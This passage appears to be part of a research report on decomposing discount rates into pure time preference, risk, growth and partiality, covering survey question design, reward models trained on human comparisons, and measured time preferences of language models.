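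If a respondent treats sharing an era as a tie, w(t) depends only on the date, as pure time preference does. A person with ρ = 1% and θ = 0 then makes the same choices as a person with ρ = 0 and θ = 1%. No crossed design can separate them, because no beneficiary can be later without also being further away in time. They differ only in how they would justify their choices, which still matters to a developer who wants to remove one component and keep the other.

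The analyst then has to ask people for their reasons. For example, a survey could ask whether people living in 300 years would be just as entitled to favour their contemporaries over us. Someone who favours contemporaries out of loyalty should say yes, and someone who thinks earlier benefits are better from every point of view should say no. A yes is weaker evidence than a no, because an impatient person may also think everyone is entitled to favour their own present.

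## How the wording and difficulty of questions change the measured rate

Researchers guarantee survival, specify future wealth or compare relatives with strangers to change one feature of a survey question, then attribute the change in the rate to one component. But the rate also changes when the people, dates and benefits stay the same and only the way of asking differs, so an analyst can mistake an effect of wording for a component.

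### The rates behind the pollution survey

Cropper and colleagues asked their questions by telephone in three polls, giving different households different delays.

| Delay | Households | Later lives the median respondent wanted for one life today | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 475 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 480 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 462 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 528 | 11 | 4.8% |
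| 100 years | 442 | 44 | 3.8% |

Some respondents gave extreme answers that the medians don't show. With a 100-year delay, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. At each delay, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Of those asked about a ten-year delay, 12% said that no number of later lives would change their mind. These respondents have no exchange rate between present and later lives, so they have no composite discount rate to separate into components.

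Cropper and colleagues first tried written questions about specific programmes, such as hazardous-waste disposal. Making the later programme more attractive did not increase its support, because people reacted to details such as incineration. The final version left the details out, and the answers became orderly. But this also left respondents to imagine why the later programme might fail or prove unnecessary.

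The order of the questions also affected the measured rate. In the national poll, half the respondents chose between sums of money before they chose between lives. Their fitted discount rate for lives started at 37%, compared with 30% for those who chose between lives first. That seven-point gap is more than twice the 2.8% rate in the earlier example.

### Other ways to ask about the same lives

In 2003 Frederick tested how much such results depend on the question format. He surveyed 401 people about saving lives now or later, using seven formats: choice, matching, rating, total, sequence, equity and context. The implied rates varied widely, and many formats showed no preference for present over future generations. In a matching question, respondents name the number of lives saved later that would be as good as saving a given number now. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues report in *How to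 measure discount rates?* that matching gave lower rates than choice.

Frederick suspected that choice questions encourage discounting. Asking people to choose between saving 100 lives now and saving more lives later implies that later lives should count for less, since "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question".

The table gives an illustrative question for four of the formats, with the considerations each seems likely to evoke or suppress.

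| Format | Illustrative question | Evokes | Suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Would you save 100 people now or 200 in 25 years? | Reasons the later programme might fail or be unnecessary | The option of saying that all lives count equally |
| Matching | How many people saved in 25 years would be as good as 100 saved now? | Balancing two numbers | The hint that later lives should count for less |
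| Equity | Is a death this year worse than a death in 25 years, less bad or equally bad? | The equal moral status of the two people | Doubt about the programme, since both deaths happen |
| Sequence | Is it better to save 300, 200 and 100 people in the next three generations, or 100, 200 and 300? | Fairness between generations | The number of lives the respondent would give up, since the totals are equal |

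A respondent can give different answers to different question formats without being inconsistent. Suppose someone has no time preference or partiality but thinks the later programme has a 50% chance of failing. They will value saving 200 lives later the same as saving 100 now, yet call a later death and a present one equally bad. Their doubt about the programme affects only the choice question, because the equity question measures only pure time preference and partiality.

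A respondent with no settled view, who takes a hint from each question, could give the same two answers. Asking for the chance that the programme fails would help distinguish this respondent from the first, who should say about 50%. The respondent who takes hints has no particular reason to give that figure.

### Naming a number or choosing from a list

Hardisty and colleagues compared choice and matching in 316 online participants who had passed an attention check. Participants imagined that their city would pay each citizen $300 now or a different sum in 1, 10 or 50 years. The matching group named the later sum that would be as good as $300 now. One choice group worked through a fixed list of choices, with later sums as high as $85,000. For the other choice group, a program selected each new pair of sums to narrow down the point of indifference.

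With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), the median k was 0.74 for matching, 1.59 for the fixed list and 2.55 for the adaptive choices. At these values, $300 now is worth as much as $522, $777 and $1,065 in a year. The ranking changes if the analyst fits a constant yearly rate instead. The medians are then 23% for matching, 18% for the fixed list and 34% for the adaptive choices, so the list shows less discounting than matching.

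The options offered also influenced the answers. Participants who started with the smallest later sums chose the immediate $300 at first and tended to stick with it, so they appeared less patient than those who started at $85,000. People who made choices before the matching task also had higher discount rates on that task.

An earlier study from the same laboratory offered $250 now or between $230 and $410 in a year, and found a k of only 0.28. Part of the difference arises because the offers stopped at $410. Anyone who refused $410 has a k above 0.64, but the study could not measure how far above.

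Matching avoids suggesting an answer, but people find it harder. Participants also put a money value on a lasting change in air quality, starting immediately or later. In the matching group, 38% valued a change starting in 50 years more than an immediate one, compared with 7% for the fixed list and 11% for the adaptive choices. Hardisty and colleagues attribute nearly all of these matching answers to confusion. This explanation is plausible because a permanent improvement that starts now provides everything that one starting in 50 years would, plus 50 more years of cleaner air. In other cases, a preference for the future may not be a mistake.

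Choices also predicted behaviour better than matching did. At the end of the study, participants chose between $100 immediately and $200 in a year, and two participants received real money. For gains, the rate from the fixed list correlated with this choice at 0.67, while the rate from matching correlated at 0.07. This makes the list more useful for forecasting similar choices. It doesn't show that the list measures people's values better, because a format that encourages impatience could affect both the hypothetical and the real choice.

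### When a delay is hard to value

People may also appear to discount because they find delayed payments hard to value. Someone unsure what £100 in seven years is worth to them may settle on a middling figure, and give a similar one for £100 in a month. Their answers then vary too little with the length of the delay.

Suppose a person's true weights fall at a constant 2.8% a year, but their answers mix the true weight with a default of one half:

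reported weight = 0.6 · D(t) + 0.4 · 0.5

| Delay | True weight | Reported weight | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.78 | 24% |
| 5 years | 0.87 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| 25 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.8% |
| 100 years | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.4% |

The person seems very impatient over short delays and patient over long ones. Present bias, an uncertain hazard and fading family ties can each make the measured rate fall with delay in this way, but none of them applies here.

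Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this explanation with tasks that involve the arithmetic of discounting but no delay. In an ordinary task, participants chose between a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months, and smaller sums now. In the delay-free version, which they call an atemporal mirror, the $50 shrank by 4% twelve times and participants immediately received what was left. That payment is worth $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, to everyone, however impatient they are.

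In the delay-free task, participants still undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. The implied yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay in the ordinary task, and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps in the delay-free task, which is 86% as much. Participants' answers to the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that they share some of the same errors.

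Enke and colleagues also measured cognitive uncertainty, meaning people's doubt about whether their choices reflect what they prefer. After each list of choices about delayed money, 645 participants said how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the range their choices implied. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and when the same list came up twice, their answers differed 60% of the time. When people were certain and consistent, the measured rate fell with delay only a tenth as strongly as it did otherwise. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors in valuation cause at least 90% of the fall.

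When the researchers made the questions harder by writing amounts of money or dates as arithmetic expressions and setting a 25-second limit, average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2% and the measured rate fell more steeply with delay. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Some of them may regard their impatience as a mistake, though nervous people may also follow more advice of any kind.

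### What the 90% figure covers

The 90% refers to how much the rate falls as delays get longer, not to the rate itself. In the example above, difficulty causes all of the fall from 24% to 1.4%, yet the person's true discount rate is 2.8%. The figure also comes from comparing decisions people made with and without doubt, and people who are certain and consistent may differ in other ways, including in how they discount. The evidence comes from choices about money and food vouchers over at most seven years, not about lives over 25 or 100 years.

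Difficulty does not seem to explain all present bias. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, people's rates in the ordinary tasks fell by three to four percentage points, and the effect was no larger among people with more doubt. The equivalent change in the delay-free tasks raised the rate. The researchers also estimated the present-bias factor b from the shape of the discount curve, but this method gave 0.85 even for the delay-free tasks. Asking about equal delays with different starting dates is therefore a safer way to measure b than fitting a curve.

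*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) used tasks similar to the delay-free ones to study risk, and critics have challenged them. Participants valued a certain payment of 10% of $25 much as they valued a 10% chance of $25, which suggests that common distortions in choices about risk come from the difficulty of the questions. The blog Data Colada points out that 75% of the participants made errors in the comprehension questions. The median answers of the other 25% were correct for the certain amounts but still showed the usual distortions for lotteries. Daniel Banki and colleagues make the same case in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) argues that the original result still holds for the average answers of that 25%, and that the median summarises these data poorly.

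Data Colada's explanation could also apply to time. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale. On a list running from $2 to $50, that makes the measured value too low for $50 in a month and too high for $50 in seven years. Both sides agree that noise can look like a preference, but they disagree about how noisy ordinary studies are. The evidence from doubt and inconsistency is less open to this criticism because it comes from ordinary questions about delay.

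Random answers distort the result less when the question is a single choice between two programmes. If 30% of respondents toss a coin, the share choosing the present programme is 0.7F + 0.15, where F is the share among everyone else. That share is one half exactly when F is one half, so the coin-tossers don't change the median. In the pollution poll, each household answered only one question at the 50-year delay, so guessing is unlikely to explain the median rate of 4.8%, though a widespread habit of settling on a middling exchange rate could.

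### Designing the questions

A survey should randomly assign at least two formats, such as choice and matching. If the choice group gives a rate of 2.8% and the matching group 1.2%, the analyst should report both rates and not assign the 1.6-point difference to any component unless answers about beliefs explain it. The survey should also describe the delay the same way throughout. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, discuss the possibility that a period seems shorter when the question gives its end date instead of its length. A group that reads "in 2051" may therefore look more patient than a group that reads "in 25 years".

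Randomising the order of questions lets the analyst measure how much earlier answers affect later ones. If the effect is large, the analyst can use only each person's first task, as Hardisty and colleagues did for most of their comparisons. Choice lists should run upwards for half the respondents and downwards for half, and should include options that let people express a zero or negative rate.

Comprehension checks should have answers that don't depend on anyone's values. Someone who would rather save 50 people today than 100 people today, all else equal, has probably misread the question, but someone who would rather save 100 people later than 100 today may have understood it. The analyst should report results with and without people who fail the checks, using both means and medians, because the dispute over Oprea's data depended on those choices. Repeating a question and asking people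 how certain they are of their answers would show how much noise remains among those who pass.

Researchers can measure the error with a control task that involves no delay. For the pollution survey, the task could describe a programme that starts with 200 people today and loses 2.8% of those remaining at each of 25 immediate steps, so that it saves about 98. Respondents would then say how many people saved for certain would be as good as this programme. Varying the number of steps shows how each true weight turns into a reported one. If the reported weights follow the 60/40 formula above, a reported weight of 0.72 at five years corresponds to a true weight of 0.87, and correcting for the error lowers the apparent rate from 6.5% to 2.8%.

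This control gives the analyst a set of related tasks with known right answers, which Shah and colleagues' method for learning biases required. The correction still assumes that people make the same errors with and without a delay. The correlation of 0.34 only partly supports this assumption, so the analyst should also check whether the correction brings the rates from different formats closer together.

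## What reward models trained on human comparisons learn about time

The comparisons used to train reward models usually lack the controls available to a survey designer, who can vary the format, guarantee survival and add control tasks. An annotator reads two answers or watches two recordings and marks the better one. The reward model learns from these marks, and the developer then trains an AI system to earn high scores from it. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

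### What the training keeps

The standard training method uses the two-option softmax rule, also called the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(score of chosen − score of rejected)))

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer saving 100 people now to saving 160 in 25 years. If saving 100 now scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 for each annotator who chose it and 1.31 for each who chose the other option, an average of 0.58. The average would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.67 if they were two points apart. Training therefore produces a gap of one point.

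Time preference, risk, growth or partiality can each produce the 73%, so the scores reflect which of the two programmes people favoured and how strongly, but not why.

A reward model that gives each outcome a single score can still learn to respond separately to delay and risk if the comparisons vary the stated chance of success independently of the date. A developer could then change one phrase in a description and measure how much the score changes. In ordinary comparisons, later benefits also tend to be less certain and to go to strangers, and the descriptions often don't say so, so the effect of delay on the score can be mixed with the effects of risk and partiality.

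### Beliefs that look like values

Suppose an annotator thinks the later programme has a 50% chance of cancellation, and so values its 160 lives at 80. The reward model learns the value of 80. If the AI system then applies its own forecast of a 50% chance of cancellation, it corrects for the same risk twice and counts only 40 lives. If the programme is certain to go ahead, the system should count 160 lives, but the reward model's score still reflects 80.

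In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study a similar effect that comes from annotators' beliefs about an AI system's abilities. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. An annotator who expects flawless driving should prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes should prefer the safer road. Their model therefore assumes the future behaviour that the annotator expects, rather than the perfect behaviour that is usually assumed. It scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the annotator expects the system to do in that situation.

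Their main theorem limits the damage from a mistaken belief. Suppose an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, compared with the belief that would produce the best trained system. The system then loses at most

δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10. With γ = 0.973, the factor for the 2.8% discounter, it can cost up to 37. These are upper limits, and they assume that annotators choose without noise and that the system learns each situation separately.

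Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with a cliff, varying both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated annotator thought it did. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 when the annotator knew this, but 3.47 when the annotator thought half its moves were random. At three of the four rates of random movement tested, the agent did best when the annotator knew the true rate. At the fourth, 10%, the agent did better when the annotator assumed that no moves were random (3.11) than when the annotator knew the true rate (1.47).

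The study also included an experiment with people. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it crash, and a third group saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving. If we drew one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The third group did not differ significantly from either.

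Applying these results to discounting is an inference, because the beliefs were about driving ability, not survival or growth. But someone who expects a car to crash and someone who expects a government to cancel a programme both rate an option lower because of what they think will happen next. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of the system's behaviour. For a programme 25 years away, the nearest equivalent is telling annotators its chance of success, but people only partly believe the stated figure.

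### A declining rate that nobody holds

Reward models usually learn from many annotators at once. Suppose half discount at 0% a year and half at 4%. The average weight they give to a benefit t years away is

D(t) = ½ + ½ exp(−0.04t)

The average weight on the benefit is 0.84 at 10 years, which implies a discount rate of 1.8% a year, and 0.51 at 100 years, which implies 0.7%. It never falls below one half, because the patient annotators always give the benefit full weight.

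When annotators discount at different constant rates, the discount rate implied by their average answers falls with delay. The discount rate of a person unsure whether the hazard is high or low falls with delay for the same mathematical reason. An analyst who saw only the averages might therefore conclude that the annotators were present-biased or unsure of the hazard. Fitting each annotator's answers separately would reveal that each discounts at a constant rate.

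### Why the pooled score isn't even an average

Standard training doesn't compute this average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. Examples include an annotator's discount rate and doubt about a programme. Their workshop paper, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, proves that with hidden context, standard training combines the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

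If every pair of options appears equally often and each option can have any score, a reward model at the lowest loss ranks options by how often they win. This is because its predicted win rate for each option, averaged over the option's opponents, equals the observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

The result can depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose the same two groups of annotators, choosing without noise, compare saving 100 people now, saving 200 in 25 years and a third option. The patient half value the later programme at 200 present lives and the impatient half at 74. The average is 137, so by that measure the later programme is better than saving 100 people now.

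| Third option | Win rate of 100 now | Win rate of 200 later | Higher score | Apparent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 90 now | 75% | 50% | 100 now | Above 2.8% |
| Save 190 in 25 years | 50% | 75% | 200 later | Below 2.8% |

In both rows, annotators split evenly between the two main programmes. The present programme wins in the first row because everyone prefers it to saving 90 now, while only the patient half prefer the later programme to saving 90 now. The fitted model predicts that 68% of annotators would choose the present programme over the later one, though only half do. A developer could therefore make the same people look more or less patient by changing the third option.

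The developer cannot recover the average value from these answers. If the patient half discounted at 2% instead of 0%, they would value the later programme at 121 and still give the same answers in the first row. But the average value would fall from 137 to 97, and the present programme would be better. To find the average, the developer has to record who gave each answer and vary the number of lives enough to estimate each person's rate.

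In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, one of its authors says that the learned ranking sometimes does match the underlying values, but that annotators have an incentive to misreport. In the first row, patient annotators could lower the present programme's score by pretending they would rather save 90 people now than 100.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. In their tests on chatbot data, this method detected hidden context and made the chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safety training. A developer who saw a wide range for a later programme could tell that annotators disagree, but not whether they disagree about the value of later lives or about the programme's chance of success.

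### Teaching annotators a rule

Another approach is to change how people make the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants to compare options by the rule that the learning algorithm assumes people follow. The participants compared routes in a delivery game where players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. One rule ranked routes by total points so far, and the other by regret, or how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

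Training people to follow either rule brought their choices significantly closer to it, though each condition had only ten participants. The effect carried over to a new game for the points rule but not for the regret rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people.

Choices that followed a rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model. In the original game, people trained on the points rule followed it more closely, but an algorithm that assumed this rule learned less well from their choices than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to identify rewards under that rule.

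Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards the points rule, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

The delivery game had no discounting, so the study doesn't test whether such training works for time. A developer who tried it would have to decide which parts of the judgement to standardise. Telling annotators to assume a 90% chance of success would standardise a belief without changing their values. But telling them to count every life equally, regardless of date, would replace their values with the developer's, so the resulting scores might be time-neutral but wouldn't measure the annotators' own time preference.

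### Collecting reasons with choices

Annotators could also explain their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use such reasons to separate features that occur together in the training data. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red during training. A reward model could therefore predict every training preference from colour without learning about size.

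Their method represents both the recording and the reason ("the cube is larger") as lists of numbers, or vectors. If φ is the recording's vector and ψ is the reason's, the part of φ that points in the direction of the reason is

(φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

Training requires this part to predict the preference. The strict version also penalises any difference between the two recordings' scores that comes from the remaining part. This makes the model less likely to use colour when the stated reason is size.

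Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. A standard reward model chose the right recording in 54% of pairs, or 60% if it had also trained on a second task. The strict version with reasons reached 82%. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so a developer might not need to ask for one every time. The gains varied, and when the models trained on four tasks, reasons gave no improvement on the one that involved pulling a cube.

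Discounting poses a similar problem, with lateness and uncertainty in place of colour and size. If later programmes in the training data are nearly always less certain, a reward model can learn to score them lower because of the date itself. An annotator who writes "it might be cancelled" could help the model learn to respond to the risk instead. Hwang and colleagues did not try this, so neither of these two studies tests its remedy on discounting.

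The experiments used computer-generated preferences and reasons. In a second set of tasks, the program was more likely to cite a feature as a reason the more that feature had contributed to the preference. People may report their reasons less accurately. If impatient annotators cite uncertainty because it sounds more respectable, the method would record their impatience as uncertainty.

Mixed motives are also a problem. Suppose doubt and pure time preference each account for half of someone's discount, but the person mentions only doubt. The strict version would train the reward model to attribute the whole choice to doubt. A looser version only trains it to give the stated reason more weight than everything else, which fits mixed motives better but did worse on the cubes. Annotators could instead divide 100 points among their reasons, although the training method would have to change to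 use those points.

### Discounting in language models

People increasingly use language models to compare outcomes, and researchers have measured the models' discounting with the methods used on people. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, researchers calculated the weight the model gave to later money from the sum at which it was equally likely to choose either option. A hyperbolic curve fitted these weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models, though the main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

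A model can discount hyperbolically and still give little weight to the distant future. With k = 0.2 a year, the hyperbolic weight at 25 years is 0.17, compared with 0.78 at a constant annual rate of 1%.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They report discount rates three to eight times below a human benchmark of k = 0.013 a day. At the benchmark rate, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now, compared with $95 at the rate of 0.0016 they found for the Claude and Gemini models they tested. The threefold gap comes from a small Qwen model playing a person addicted to heroin. Without that role, the models' rates were five to eight times below the benchmark.

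The researchers also used a second method, changing the later payment until the model switched instead of using fixed sums. This raised the small Qwen model's average k from 0.0025 to 0.076, well above the human benchmark. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it sometimes never switched, and it once chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week.

The order of the options also mattered. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later payment when it came second in the prompt, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Averaging the two results would suggest a moderate preference for the later payment, but the model was mostly choosing whichever option came second. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the later payment about 90% of the time, and order had little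 effect. The instability of small models is therefore weak evidence about more capable ones.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with published findings on human judgement. It varied both the delay and the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the earlier one. A small Qwen model required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of ordinary discounting. A Qwen model with twice as many parameters required more, as people do.

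Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that some reasoning models chose later options when prompted to be future-oriented. The models adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

These experiments vary the amount, the delay or the instructions, but none independently varies the chance of payment and the recipient's future wealth and closeness, so they can only measure a composite discount. It is also unclear what some components of that discount would mean for a model choosing money for itself, since it has no household budget and will not die before the payment arrives.

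The models' explanations don't settle why they choose as they do. The small Qwen model cited inflation as a reason to refuse a payment due in seven days. In another case it wrote that it preferred $14 today and then chose the later payment. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could use to push it towards long-term or short-term answers, but this direction doesn't show the reasons for those answers.

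Crossed designs would be easier to run on models than on people. A researcher could ask thousands of versions of the pollution question, varying the date, the chance of success, the recipients' wealth and their relation to the chooser. The results would show how the model responds to each description. The researcher would need evidence that people respond the same way before treating the results as measurements of human values.

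### Whether the annotators are the source

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the reward model has tendencies before it sees any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how long these tendencies last. They used ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to rank every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?"

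Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The same differences appeared in the language models they were built on. When Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

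Training on more data, about 100,000 comparisons, largely removed the difference between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the group's training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

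Christian and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that a reward model's discounting comes only from its annotators, although the study did not test time preference. Language models already differ in how they treat delay. General training data probably contain few direct comparisons between benefits at different dates, so training may do little to change how the original model treats delay.

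A developer can test whether a reward model's discount comes from the annotators or from the underlying language model by training reward models from two different language models on the same comparisons about time. If one reward model values a life in 25 years at 0.5 of a life today and the other at 0.7, the annotators can't be the source of the difference. If both give 0.5, the annotators are more likely to be the source of the discount, but the two language models may also have learned the same discount from similar text. Training new reward models from the same two language models with the annotators' choices reversed would help to distinguish these explanations, because the discount should change only if it comes from the comparisons.

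## Removing one component and checking the result

A developer who wants an AI system to ignore people's pure time preference has to subtract it from the composite discount rate. Suppose a respondent's choices about money for future people fit a rate of 3% a year. Pure time preference might account for 2%, with doubt about survival, expected growth and partiality making up the other 1%. Or it might account for only 0.5%, with those other factors making up 2.5%. Both accounts predict the same choices, but setting pure time preference to zero leaves a rate of 1% on the first account and 2.5% on the second.

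| Account | ρ | Rate without ρ | Weight at 100 years | Weight at 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 2% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.135 |
| Patient | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.08 | 0.007 |

Before the correction, an outcome in 100 years has a weight of 0.05 under both accounts. Afterwards, its weight is over four times as large under the impatient account as under the patient one, and an outcome in 200 years has 20 times as much weight. Removing impatience therefore increases the weight of the future more when the developer finds more of it.

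An error of e in ρ multiplies the corrected weight by exp(et). To get the weight within a factor of two, the developer needs to know ρ to within 2.8 percentage points at 25 years and 0.35 points at 200 years. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives 0 to 1% as the plausible range for pure time preference. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the weight at 100 years by a factor of 2.7.

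These figures assume that the survey states how large the benefits are. If an algorithm has to infer the benefits too, Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that even knowing the discount function perfectly may not be enough to determine what a patient version of the person should do.

### A design that measures all four components

A hypothetical survey about money for people living 50 years from now combines the earlier methods. It fixes risk with a guarantee, growth by telling respondents that the recipients will be as well off as people today, and closeness by choosing recipients with the same ties at both dates. Saying nothing about a condition leaves it open. Researchers assign respondents at random to four groups.

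| Left open | Weight at 50 years | Yearly rate | What the rate contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.5% | ρ |
| Risk | 0.61 | 1.0% | ρ + h |
| Growth | 0.37 | 2.0% | ρ + ηg |
| Closeness | 0.61 | 1.0% | ρ + θ |

The first row gives ρ = 0.5%. Subtracting ρ from the rates in the other rows gives h = 0.5%, ηg = 1.5% and θ = 0.5%. If the components are additive, a fifth group with all three conditions open should have a rate of 3.0%.

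This prediction tests the additive model because the estimates did not use the fifth group's answers. If the observed rate is 3.6%, the additive model is wrong, and the extra 0.6 points cannot be attributed to any single component. The gap could arise, for example, because respondents feel less connected to future people when they imagine them as rich.

Three more groups, each with two conditions open, can show which conditions push the rate above the additive prediction. The additive model predicts 2.5% for risk and growth, 1.5% for risk and closeness, and 2.5% for growth and closeness. If only the growth-and-closeness group differs from the prediction, with a rate of 3.1%, those two conditions interact. In that case, removing partiality lowers the rate by 1.1 points when growth is open but by 0.5 points when growth is fixed, so the analyst cannot report a single value of θ.

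The test needs a large sample because errors accumulate in the prediction, which adds three measured rates and subtracts the first group's rate twice. If each group's rate has a standard error of 0.2 points, the gap between prediction and observation has a standard error of 0.57, so a gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. If each group's standard error is 0.1, the same gap is about twice its standard error. Reaching 0.1 takes about 400 people per group if individual rates have a standard deviation of two points.

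Passing the test doesn't prove the labels are right. If respondents doubt the guarantee, the analyst still counts some risk as ρ, but all five groups can give exactly the rates the additive model predicts.

### Designs that cannot separate the components

Each group in the survey provides one equation,

rate = ρ + h·x₁ + ηg·x₂ + θ·x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if risk, growth and closeness are open and 0 if they are fixed. Solving for the four components takes at least four equations, none of which follows from the others. If the equations fall short of this, the design is singular.

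Suppose every group that leaves risk open also leaves closeness open. The survey might compare a guaranteed payment to the respondent's own descendants with an unguaranteed payment to strangers. The four groups could then look like this:

| Left open | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% |
| Risk and closeness | 1.5% |
| Growth | 2.0% |
| Risk, closeness and growth | 3.0% |

There are four groups and four unknowns, but the last group's rate equals the second plus the third minus the first, so it doesn't provide a fourth independent equation. The data determine the sum h + θ = 1.0% but not the two values separately, so h = 1% with θ = 0 fits as well as h = 0.2% with θ = 0.8%.

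If the study leaves out the group with everything fixed, and every remaining group has exactly one condition open, the answers can't determine ρ. The analyst can raise ρ by 0.3 percentage points, lower each of the other three components by the same amount, and fit the answers equally well. With the rates from the first design, ρ could be anything from 0 to 1%.

Records of real choices, including the comparisons used to train reward models, are rarely exactly singular but often come close. If risk and closeness have a correlation of 0.95 across the data, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Getting the same precision as in the uncorrelated case takes about ten times as much data.

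### Testing the corrected model

A developer who removes risk from a model can compare the model's predictions with the choices of people who were guaranteed the benefit. The same kind of check works for growth and partiality. Pure time preference is harder to check, because a survey question about a delayed benefit has to include the delay.

Researchers can reproduce the future's risk, growth and social distance in a benefit that arrives today. In the first design, the components other than ρ add up to 2.5% a year, which gives a weight of 0.29 at 50 years. Researchers could ask respondents to value a benefit that has a 78% chance of arriving today and goes to people who are about twice as rich as average and feel as distant as people living in 50 years. These numbers assume that respondents expect 1.5% growth, with η = 1. If the corrected model is right, this benefit should also have a weight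 of about 0.29.

If the weight is 0.35 instead, the present-day version accounts for a rate of only 2.1%. The other 0.4 points may be time preference that the correction missed, or they may come from how people react to a stated 78% chance. Researchers should therefore vary that chance before drawing a conclusion.

### Deciding with a range of answers

Few data sets come from a design this complete, so a developer will often have several decompositions that fit. The equivalent in inverse reinforcement learning is the feasible set, which *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes as all the rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or close enough to optimal. The paper proposes a graded measure of how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible under each reward. This suits human data, because one careless answer no longer rules out an otherwise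 good explanation.

A developer can start by working out which decisions depend on the split. With ρ removed, for example, a programme that pays 1,000 in 100 years is worth 368 today on the impatient account and 82 on the patient one. It is worth funding on both accounts if it costs less than 82, and on neither if it costs more than 368. The developer needs to know ρ only if the cost falls between those two figures.

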